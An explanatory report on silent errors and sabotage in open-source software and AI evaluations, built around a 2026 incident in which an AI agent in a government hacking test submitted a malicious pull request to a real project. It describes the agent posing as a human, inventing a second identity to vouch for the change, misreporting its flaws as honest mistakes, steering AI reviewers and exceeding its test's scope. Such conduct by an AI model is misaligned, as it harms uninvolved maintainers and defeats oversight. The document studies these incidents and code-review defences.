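Security holes and silent errors can both survive for years, but silent errors are harder to confirm. A tester can prove that a security hole exists by using it to read a forbidden file. To prove that a number is wrong, the tester needs the right number, and nobody knows in advance exactly how well a new model should perform. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of their nine kinds of silent bug had no fully general test, so each function needed its own rule.

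Small errors also have many innocent explanations. If a model scores two points lower than expected, the cause could be the training data, the settings, the hardware or chance, so engineers may reasonably decide not to investigate. The direction of the error probably matters too, because developers have more reason to check the grader when their model scores badly, as with CORE-Bench, than when it scores unexpectedly well.

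These difficulties are the same whether the error is an accident or sabotage, and a comparison that detects one kind of error can detect the other. But passing the comparison is less reassuring if the error may be deliberate, because the author could have seen the tests beforehand. Projects can reduce this risk by having someone else write the reference version and by keeping some tests private.

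An error found late is harder to fix in training than in evaluation. METR could correct its code and recalculate the time horizons from results it already had. A company that finds a silent error in its training framework can correct the code just as quickly, but the models it has already trained will still be affected, and the only sure remedy is to retrain them.

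## The malicious pull request by Claude Mythos 5

The errors in VibeTensor, PyTorch and the evaluation libraries were, as far as anyone knows, accidents, but in July 2026 an AI agent deliberately submitted harmful code to an open-source project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills at the time. Nobody had told it to attack the project, whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test.

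### The exercise

The institute tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In this exercise, an agent had to break into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, the institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to the institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, both choices were common practice in such tests.

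On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had opened a malicious pull request on a public GitHub project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun acting against outsiders on 25 July.

The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

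| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs had been independent and identically set up, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. These shares are a fairer measure of how likely each model is to do this than the eight- or ninefold difference in the last column. Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by one agent, and the total depends on how the reviewers divided that effort into separate actions.

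The runs were not independent, however. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which would distort the comparison if one model received more of them. Later simulations are better evidence of how the models differ.

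### How the attempt failed

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network, and the permitted methods the agent tried failed. The agent then noticed that a machine on the range contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine would download malicious code if the agent could add that code to a GitHub repository.

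The agent had little reason to think it had chosen the right repository. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own analysis, explains that the agent found the repository by searching GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise.

The agent opened its pull request and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer became suspicious, ran some of the agent's other uploaded code in an isolated environment, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. In response, the agent created a second identity and used it to vouch for the change by email and in the GitHub discussion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, then pretended to correct them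 while trying to add the malicious code again.

A maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended.

The second identity served much the same purpose as the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz. But the agent spent only days on its attempt and had no record of useful contributions to make its request believable, whereas Jia Tan spent years building one. A more patient attacker would have been harder to refuse. The institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and the outcome depended on people being alert.

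Mythos 5 also tried to influence other AI systems. It sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their coding tools to run harmful code, and it left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to steer that reviewer. Such steering is a risk for companies like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, because an AI reviewer has to read text that the attacker wrote.

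The two organisations' accounts differ on one point. The institute says that no agent tried to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, or attack the institute's systems. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that in six of the eight other runs Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. The institute may not have counted password guessing on the agent's own machine as an attack on its systems.

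The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

### The institute's explanation

The institute thinks the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for a way in, and some of the ways it found involved deception.

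The difficulty of the task probably made this worse. In some runs, the faulty instructions left no permitted solution. XenoSpectrum reports that this happened in 10 Mythos 5 runs, and that in 7 of them the model attacked the route it had been told to leave alone. That route was part of the simulated network, so the attacks put no outsiders at risk, but the model still disregarded a stated limit. Faulty instructions only partly explain the unsanctioned actions, because the institute also saw them in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

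The institute also blames its own choices. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no real-time monitoring designed for the test, so general security monitoring raised the alert after the agent had acted. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

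After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

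### Replaying the attack

The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Both replayed the run by restarting the model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after changing what it had read or written. They simulated replies from the outside world, so the model could not affect anyone.

Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays just before the agent submitted its malicious change. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. With each version of the summary, they let the model continue its task in some trials and asked it questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test in others.

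With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials, either by preparing a further attack or by carrying one out. The model gave the right answer from the same summary, so it cannot have attacked for lack of information. But Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the researchers asked their questions separately, so the model did not acknowledge the harm and then attack in the same trial.

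The researchers next added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 trials, whereas 16 facts about the maintainer had not stopped it in any trial. This supports the institute's view that the missing prohibition mattered, but it also shows that a prohibition is not a dependable safeguard, at least in a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would more often put such limits in the original instructions, which the researchers did not test here.

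Even when models stopped, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, so somebody would still have had to find and clean them up.

Anthropic also replayed the run from different points. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up once the attack has begun.

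Timing may explain why Anthropic found a drop from 83% to 13% while the institute found that extra facts made no difference. The institute's replays began when the plan was already far advanced, and Anthropic's late replays gave a similar result to the institute's. The type of edit may also matter, because Anthropic put the concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the institute put facts into a summary and left the model to draw the conclusion.

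### The belief that the maintainer was simulated

During the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and reasoned that the designers of the test had created them. It is hard to know what a model believes, but researchers can check whether its stated reasons support its conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of invalid reason that appeared in the answers. For example:

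- The repository contained an instruction file for Claude, which Mythos 5 took as bait for an attacker. Many real programmers use AI assistants, and projects such as vLLM and llama.cpp publish instructions for agents too.
- The dates were in 2026, which Mythos 5 took as a sign of an invented world. It was in fact 2026.
- A proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack.

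All 15 reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the model had simply been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it probably engaged in motivated reasoning, letting its wish to finish the task influence how it read the evidence.

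The pattern is good evidence of a bias, but it does not establish that the bias caused the attack. Tech Times UK reports the institute's warning that the model may have been justifying a plan it was already following. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the model attacked.

An agent's log can help maintainers tell whether a suspicious change is sabotage or a bug, but the reasoning in the log may be misleading. Anthropic found that a monitor it was testing, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed another attack by Mythos 5 that summer because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the attack reliably. Maintainers should therefore give more weight to the commands an agent ran than to its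 explanation of them.

### Other models in simulation

To find out how common such attacks are, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, a model continued from a summary of failed attempts and could choose to attack someone outside the scope of the task, such as an open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to such a target:

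| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
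| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's zero less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only when it meets an obstacle may go further as it becomes more capable. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test ended.

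In replays of the original incident, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

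These results are harder to interpret because the models sometimes suspected that their environment was fake or that their behaviour was being tested. A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside its assigned task. A model that suspects a test of its good behaviour may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned it far more often.

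### Why newer Anthropic models behaved better

Anthropic and the institute agree that newer Anthropic models attacked less. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 started the attack in at most 13% of trials. The two organisations explain the improvement differently.

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, may partly explain the lower attack rate. Its best evidence comes from a separate assessment it published in September. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning became less common on a test kept out of training. The institute replies that the newer models also recognise more often when they are being tested, and that it cannot tell which change lowered the attack rate.

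Both explanations could be right. Anthropic's experiment is evidence that training can reduce the bias, but it does not measure how much of the fall in attacks came from training. Separating the two explanations would require tests that newer models cannot tell apart from real work, and the institute says it is still trying to make its simulations more realistic.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In September, Anthropic simulated a hacking challenge whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of trials, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In the institute's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% or less. None of these figures is a general rate for the models, and a developer could make a model look safe or dangerous by choosing the scenario.

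The organisations also differ over the origin of the bias. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to information about the training, suspect that it rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Anthropic had that access and found examples of biased reasoning in its training records. But biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the training tasks directly encouraged it. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

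Anthropic has found a stronger link between training and harmful behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations. Neither the same model without this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic had tried to remove such exercises from its normal training, but thinks the ones it missed may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

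### Other attacks during tests that summer

The institute's incident was one of several. Anthropic announced three cases on 30 July and a fourth in September, all from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions in each test told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
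| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

Mythos 5's malicious package got further than its pull request because uploads to PyPI don't need approval. The agent did not have to persuade a maintainer, and other systems installed the package before anyone could object. Anthropic considers the two incidents about equally serious. It judges that the agent overstepped its task somewhat less in the institute's test, where it tried permitted methods first, but was more dishonest there. Anthropic had not previously seen a model manipulate real people in this way.

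Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that view and said it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements.

OpenAI's models also attacked real targets. In July, the company disclosed that models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another case at OpenAI's testing partner Irregular, where models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

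Two of the incidents Järviniemi and colleagues cite involved services that software developers depend on. One was an attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerned RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite cases with models from Meta and Google, so the problem is not confined to one company's training methods.

### Agents in ordinary use

All the replays and simulations involved hacking exercises, so they provide no estimate of how often an ordinary coding agent would attack a maintainer. A PyTorch contributor who asks an agent to fix a bug does not ask it to hack anything, and normally uses a model with its filters on. The institute found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and says the filters on Fable 5, its generally available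 model, would have flagged the attack immediately.

However, iTnews notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into Fable 5. Those users lack one of the protections that the institute had switched off, although their tasks and other safeguards may be quite different. Anthropic says it is preparing safety practices for them.

The mistaken belief that everything is simulated also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. The models did not necessarily do anything harmful in those cases, but the finding is a reason to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has said that the test is fake, as the institute recommends.

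The incidents left Anthropic less certain about its models. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", according to its assessment of Fable 5.1.

Some of the conditions behind the attack could arise in ordinary programming. For example, an agent might have to make a test pass when the fault is in a dependency it has no right to change. Nobody has measured whether it would then try to get the dependency changed dishonestly, but whoever sets the task can make this less likely. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that a task has a permitted solution before they start. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the model can reach the internet, whereas a false claim, as in Anthropic's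 four cases, gives the model a reason to think the internet it reaches is fake.

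## What code review catches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel to test whether reviewers would accept them. They used false names and did not warn the maintainers. In April 2021, members of the same research group began sending poor-quality patches, and many kernel developers suspected another trick. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and began reviewing all its past contributions.

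### The Linux kernel audit

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of experienced kernel developers, published the results on 5 May. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, sorted 435 past commits:

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of a revert or fix | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or reverted them | 25 |
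| No longer relevant, because the kernel had dropped the code they changed | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect and withdrawn by the author | 1 |

Very little of this had to do with the experiment, which the board linked to just five patches. Reviewers rejected three, and in one case a reviewer took time to teach the sender, who looked like a beginner, how to do the job properly. Maintainers ignored a fourth patch because they already knew its sender, "James Bond", did not exist. The researchers say that patch was an honest fix.

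A maintainer accepted the fifth patch, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood that part of the kernel and failed to create the flaw they intended. Kroah-Hartman still asked for its removal because the kernel does not accept contributions under false names. SLSA reports that review caught most but not all of the flawed patches, probably counting this one as a miss.

The researchers said in a statement quoted by LWN that they had demonstrated weaknesses in the patching process, but Mason and colleagues concluded that it had worked as intended. The evidence favours the board's conclusion, but three invalid patches are a tiny sample. Reviewers who normally catch only half of such patches would still catch all three one time in eight.

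The audit is more informative about honest mistakes, dozens of which got past the same community that had rejected every deliberate flaw. The 39 commits that needed attention include the valid patch with the false name. Excluding that patch, reviewers had accepted 64 incorrect commits from these contributors, about 15% of the total. Other developers had found 25 of them in the normal course of work, but 38 were still in the kernel when the audit began. Most of the contributions were small repairs for bugs that the university's researchers had found, so the rate may not apply to kernel patches in general.

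TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers helped with the review, and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches and added correct replacements. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the board's findings but added that a visiting student had sent four more patches from an email address the board had missed. To re-examine everything by one author, a project first has to know all the names that author used.

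The maintainers also misjudged motives. In a reply to Mason and colleagues, the developer Pavel Machek pointed out that the university had deceived the kernel community in 2020 but not in 2021. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university's addresses as bad-faith submissions. Kees Cook, a member of the board, agreed that the wording should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes.

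The researchers withdrew their paper. The board recommended that the university have an experienced developer check its patches before submission, and promised a guide for researchers who work with the kernel. Neither measure changed how the kernel reviews patches from anyone else.

### Experiments with a known flaw

An audit cannot count the flaws that everybody missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw and asking many people to review the same code.

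*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without being told that the study was about security. For 80 of them, the code put text from the user straight into a database command, a textbook flaw called SQL injection that lets an attacker change what the command does. For the other 66, the code didn't check the range of a number, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one. The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

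A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of instructions given in advance. *Less is More* gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering website users. The two flaws in the code were an error log that recorded passwords in readable form and an outdated method of scrambling stored passwords. One group received no special instructions, and another was asked to look for security problems.

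| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Passwords in the error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated scrambling method (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In the 2021 rows, the last column adds the people who found the flaw on their second look. In the 2022 rows, it describes a separate group.

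In a 2022 study, a one-line instruction to reviewers made a large difference. Many people in the uninstructed group said they had focused on other things, such as readability, and three did not consider security their responsibility. The only person in that group who noticed the passwords in the log worked for a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. Two other groups received the instruction and a security checklist, one with 22 items and one with only the seven that applied to the code. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

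Warning reviewers helps those who already know what the flaw looks like. Both flaws in the 2021 experiment came from trusting a user's input, but participants were far better at finding the better-known one. Of the 52 people who first missed the flaw involving a negative number, 45 still missed it after the warning. Eight people mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability, so finding one problem can lead reviewers to stop looking too early.

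It is unclear whether real reviewers would do better. The participants were volunteers who did not know the code and had nothing at stake, and only about half of those in the 2021 experiment found the ordinary bug. A maintainer knows the project and will have to deal with any problems the change causes. On the other hand, 357 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it, and those who did may have been more patient than average. They also had only one short change to review instead of a queue.

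For sabotage, these rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose flaws that a competent reviewer could recognise from the code on the screen, and checked this with experienced developers or security engineers. A saboteur would choose a flaw that reviewers are unlikely to recognise, so the 21% detection rate for the negative-number flaw is a better guide than the 65% for SQL injection. Participants warned in the 2021 experiment also knew that the change they were reviewing contained a vulnerability, which no maintainer knows in advance. A maintainer who treats every change as suspect will find nothing malicious in almost all of them, and neither experiment lasted long enough to measure how quickly vigilance fades.

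### Models as reviewers

A project can run a model on every change without the boredom that affects human reviewers. The Linux kernel has one of the best-documented trials of this approach. Its review system, Sashiko, passes each patch through seven stages that look for different kinds of problem, such as faulty logic, misused memory or security holes. Later stages merge duplicates, discard weak findings and write a reply to the patch's author.

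The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* reports that the system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent kernel fixes. Human reviewers had accepted all of these bugs, and the test leaves out those they caught before merging. It is therefore unfair to the reviewers to suggest, as the documentation does, that Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level. But the result is good evidence that a model can serve as a second reviewer by finding many flaws that experienced maintainers miss.

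Sashiko's false alarm rate is disputed. Its documentation puts the rate well within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false alarms as debatable. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) summarises an argument among kernel developers about whether to make Sashiko mandatory for memory management work. Andrew Morton, who wanted it to be mandatory, cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews, not of comments. The distinction matters because developers have to answer each comment. If every review made three comments and 60% of reviews contained one real bug, only 20% of the comments would be right.

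Developers can find a review tool useful even if they dislike its false alarms. In the mailing-list thread *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, one developer called it premature to email Sashiko's reviews to the memory-management developers before the false-alarm rate came down, but was already checking Sashiko's website as part of normal work.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined why such alarms can be false. In 24 real projects or parts of projects, Claude Code reported 131 possible vulnerabilities and Codex reported 44. Models often misjudged the order in which complicated code would run, so they warned about sequences of events that could not happen. They also misread what code did or failed to follow some of their instructions. In some of the specialised tools, a stronger model made fewer errors of certain kinds but more of another,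 so better models may not reduce every kind of false alarm.

Models seem more dependable when they sort warnings from an ordinary scanner. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on warnings about a company's own code. The best method was right 93% to 94% of the time. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it found, was below the 90% the company wanted, so people still had to check some of the results. The researchers think the method could replace at least one round of manual review. The method cannot find anything the scanner missed, including most violations of the unstated rules that coding agents tend to break.

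The same model can also give different answers about the same code. The Linux Foundation warns that Sashiko may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. Repeating the review helps catch bugs that a model finds only sometimes, but not those it never recognises. If a model has a 50% chance of finding a bug on each run, and the runs are independent, three runs will find it 87.5% of the time. Repetition also increases false alarms. If each run has a 2% chance of one, three runs raise that to about 6%.

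Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Such agreement would have been almost impossible if the agents had made their mistakes independently.

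This shows that models can share false alarms, but not whether they also miss the same flaws. A model may overlook a flaw in code that it or a similar model wrote, because the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the review. The 104 package names that five different models all invented are consistent with this. A direct test would have several models write code, attack that code to find its flaws, and compare how often each model detects its own flaws and those of others. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, a project that uses agents to write code has reason to choose a different company's model for the review, though the invented names suggest that the two would still not be fully independent.

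### Why most alarms about sabotage would be false

Even an excellent reviewer would raise mostly false alarms about sabotage, because sabotage is rare. Suppose that 1 pull request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a reviewer flags 90% of malicious changes and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million pull requests:

- 100 are malicious, and the reviewer flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the reviewer flags 2% of them, or 19,998
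- 90 of the 20,088 alarms are real, or about 1 in 220

If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the project would spend about 220 hours for every malicious change it found. People who investigate hundreds of false alarms in a row may also stop taking alarms seriously and dismiss a real one.

The rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows how common malicious pull requests are. The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements:

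| Version of the example | Malicious changes flagged | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 19,998 | 1 in 223 |
| The reviewer flags every malicious change | 100 | 19,998 | 1 in 201 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| The reviewer checks only the 5% of changes that touch critical files, which include all the malicious ones | 90 | 998 | 1 in 12 |
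| A second, independent reviewer with the same rates checks each alarm | 81 | 400 | 1 in 6 |

Reducing false alarms or narrowing the search makes the alarms much more useful, while perfect detection hardly helps. The last two rows depend on generous assumptions, because an attacker may target a file that nobody considers critical, and the OpenSSL case suggests that two models may not be independent.

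A pull request wrongly flagged as sabotage may still contain an honest bug. If 5% of pull requests contained a flaw worth fixing, about 70% of alarms would be correct for a reviewer with the same 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate. Projects can therefore justify AI review by the ordinary bugs it finds. They should treat an alarm as only weak evidence against the author. Some kernel developers made the mistake of giving such evidence too much weight in April 2021.

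### Practices against sabotage

Projects can also change who reviews what. The best-supported combination is to have critical files reviewed by people who know them well and to require approval from someone the author did not choose. The evidence is mainly individual cases, though, because neither experiment tested reviewers against someone trying to deceive them.

If each reviewer has a 21% chance of finding a flaw, as with the unchecked negative number, there is a 38% chance that at least one of two independent reviewers will find it. For SQL injection, the chance rises from 65% to 88%. The second reviewer adds less if both tend to miss the same flaws, which is likely when a flaw is unfamiliar to most programmers. Braz and colleagues cite several studies of real projects that linked more reviewers to better security, and one of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, that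 contradicted them. This could be partly because risky code gets more reviewers. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier research in which finding one vulnerability took several people, which made manual review expensive.

The two reviewers also have to be different people. The Minnesota researchers used two false identities, and Mythos 5 invented a second person to vouch for its change. A project can reduce this risk by choosing the second reviewer and counting only approvals from people it has already verified.

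**Critical files can have owners**, named people who know the file and must approve any change to it. The kernel case is good evidence that this knowledge helps. Maintainers quickly rejected one of the deliberate patches because it copied a bad change they had been sent before. Another failed because the people who wrote it knew the code less well than the maintainers did. But an owner can also be the attacker, as with xz, so an owner's changes need someone else's approval. PyTorch's plan to approve some changes automatically when the author can already approve changes to those files would remove that protection.

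Short changes are easier to read, and maintainers appear to prefer them. Siddiq and colleagues found that the rejection of agents' security pull requests had more to do with complexity and wordiness than with any security topic. That does not show that maintainers find more flaws in short changes. The changes in the two Braz experiments were fairly small, yet most uninstructed reviewers missed three of the four flaws. Sabotage can also span several changes that each look harmless, as with the xz test files and the build script that activated them. Someone should therefore compare each release with the previous one to check the combined effect.

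An author who plants a flaw can leave out the test that would expose it. A second person who works from the specification may include that test, but only if they think of the case. The 2022 participants were told to assume that the code passed all its tests, and it still had two vulnerabilities. Unlike opinions, tests can settle a dispute, as in the OpenSSL case. Running the code also helped the outside developer who exposed Mythos 5's attempt. But there is little direct evidence on how well a second person's tests catch sabotage. An experiment would need to plant deliberate flaws and compare how many the author's tests expose with how many a stranger's tests do.

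**Review of test data and build files.** The case for reviewing these files rests almost entirely on xz, where the attacker hid the backdoor in them. Both Braz experiments used readable Java, so they didn't measure how well reviewers detect problems in compiled test data. None of Sashiko's seven review stages is devoted to test data or build scripts. A project could require a readable program that generates each test file, then run it to confirm that it produces the same file. This would be awkward for projects like xz, which had many old test files made by hand, but someone would at least have to justify any new unreadable file submitted without such a program.

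These practices take reviewers' time, which is already short, so projects will probably have to reserve the strictest ones for a small part of the code. Sensible candidates include the system that builds releases, functions that load untrusted files, and the graders used to determine whether a model has passed a safety test.

### More findings than fixes

AI has sped up finding security flaws more than fixing them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some of those reports may have been recent, and the ledger may have been missing some fixes.

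Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each report takes one to eight hours to assess. At that rate, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need between 3 and 22 years to assess 5,000 reports. Duplicates add to the work. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people finding the same problem with the same tools at about the same time, and each sending a report that someone has to compare with the others.

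The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*. In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because it was receiving more submissions than it could assess. Some careful researchers may therefore lose a reason to look for flaws in these projects.

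Aniszczyk and colleagues ask people who report a flaw to include a demonstration, a proposed fix and a test that would catch the flaw if it returned. This can save maintainers hours. But the fix is another pull request, often from a stranger and often in security-sensitive code, so it needs the same careful review as any other change.

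## Checks on building, publishing and installing packages

Code review could not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, which bypassed the repository. Five other checks apply after review:

| Check | What it compares or signs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | A published file with one that somebody else built from the same source | Maintainers make the build repeatable, and outsiders rebuild it |
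| Provenance attestation | A signed record of the source and build process behind a file | The build platform signs it, and users check it |
| Trusted publishing | The identity of a CI job with the one the maintainer registered | The maintainer sets it up, and the registry checks each upload |
| Lock file | Each downloaded file with a hash saved earlier | The user's team creates it, and the installer checks it |
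| Waiting period | A file's upload time with the current time | The user chooses its length, and the installer applies it |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different hash, so people can compare hashes instead of whole files.

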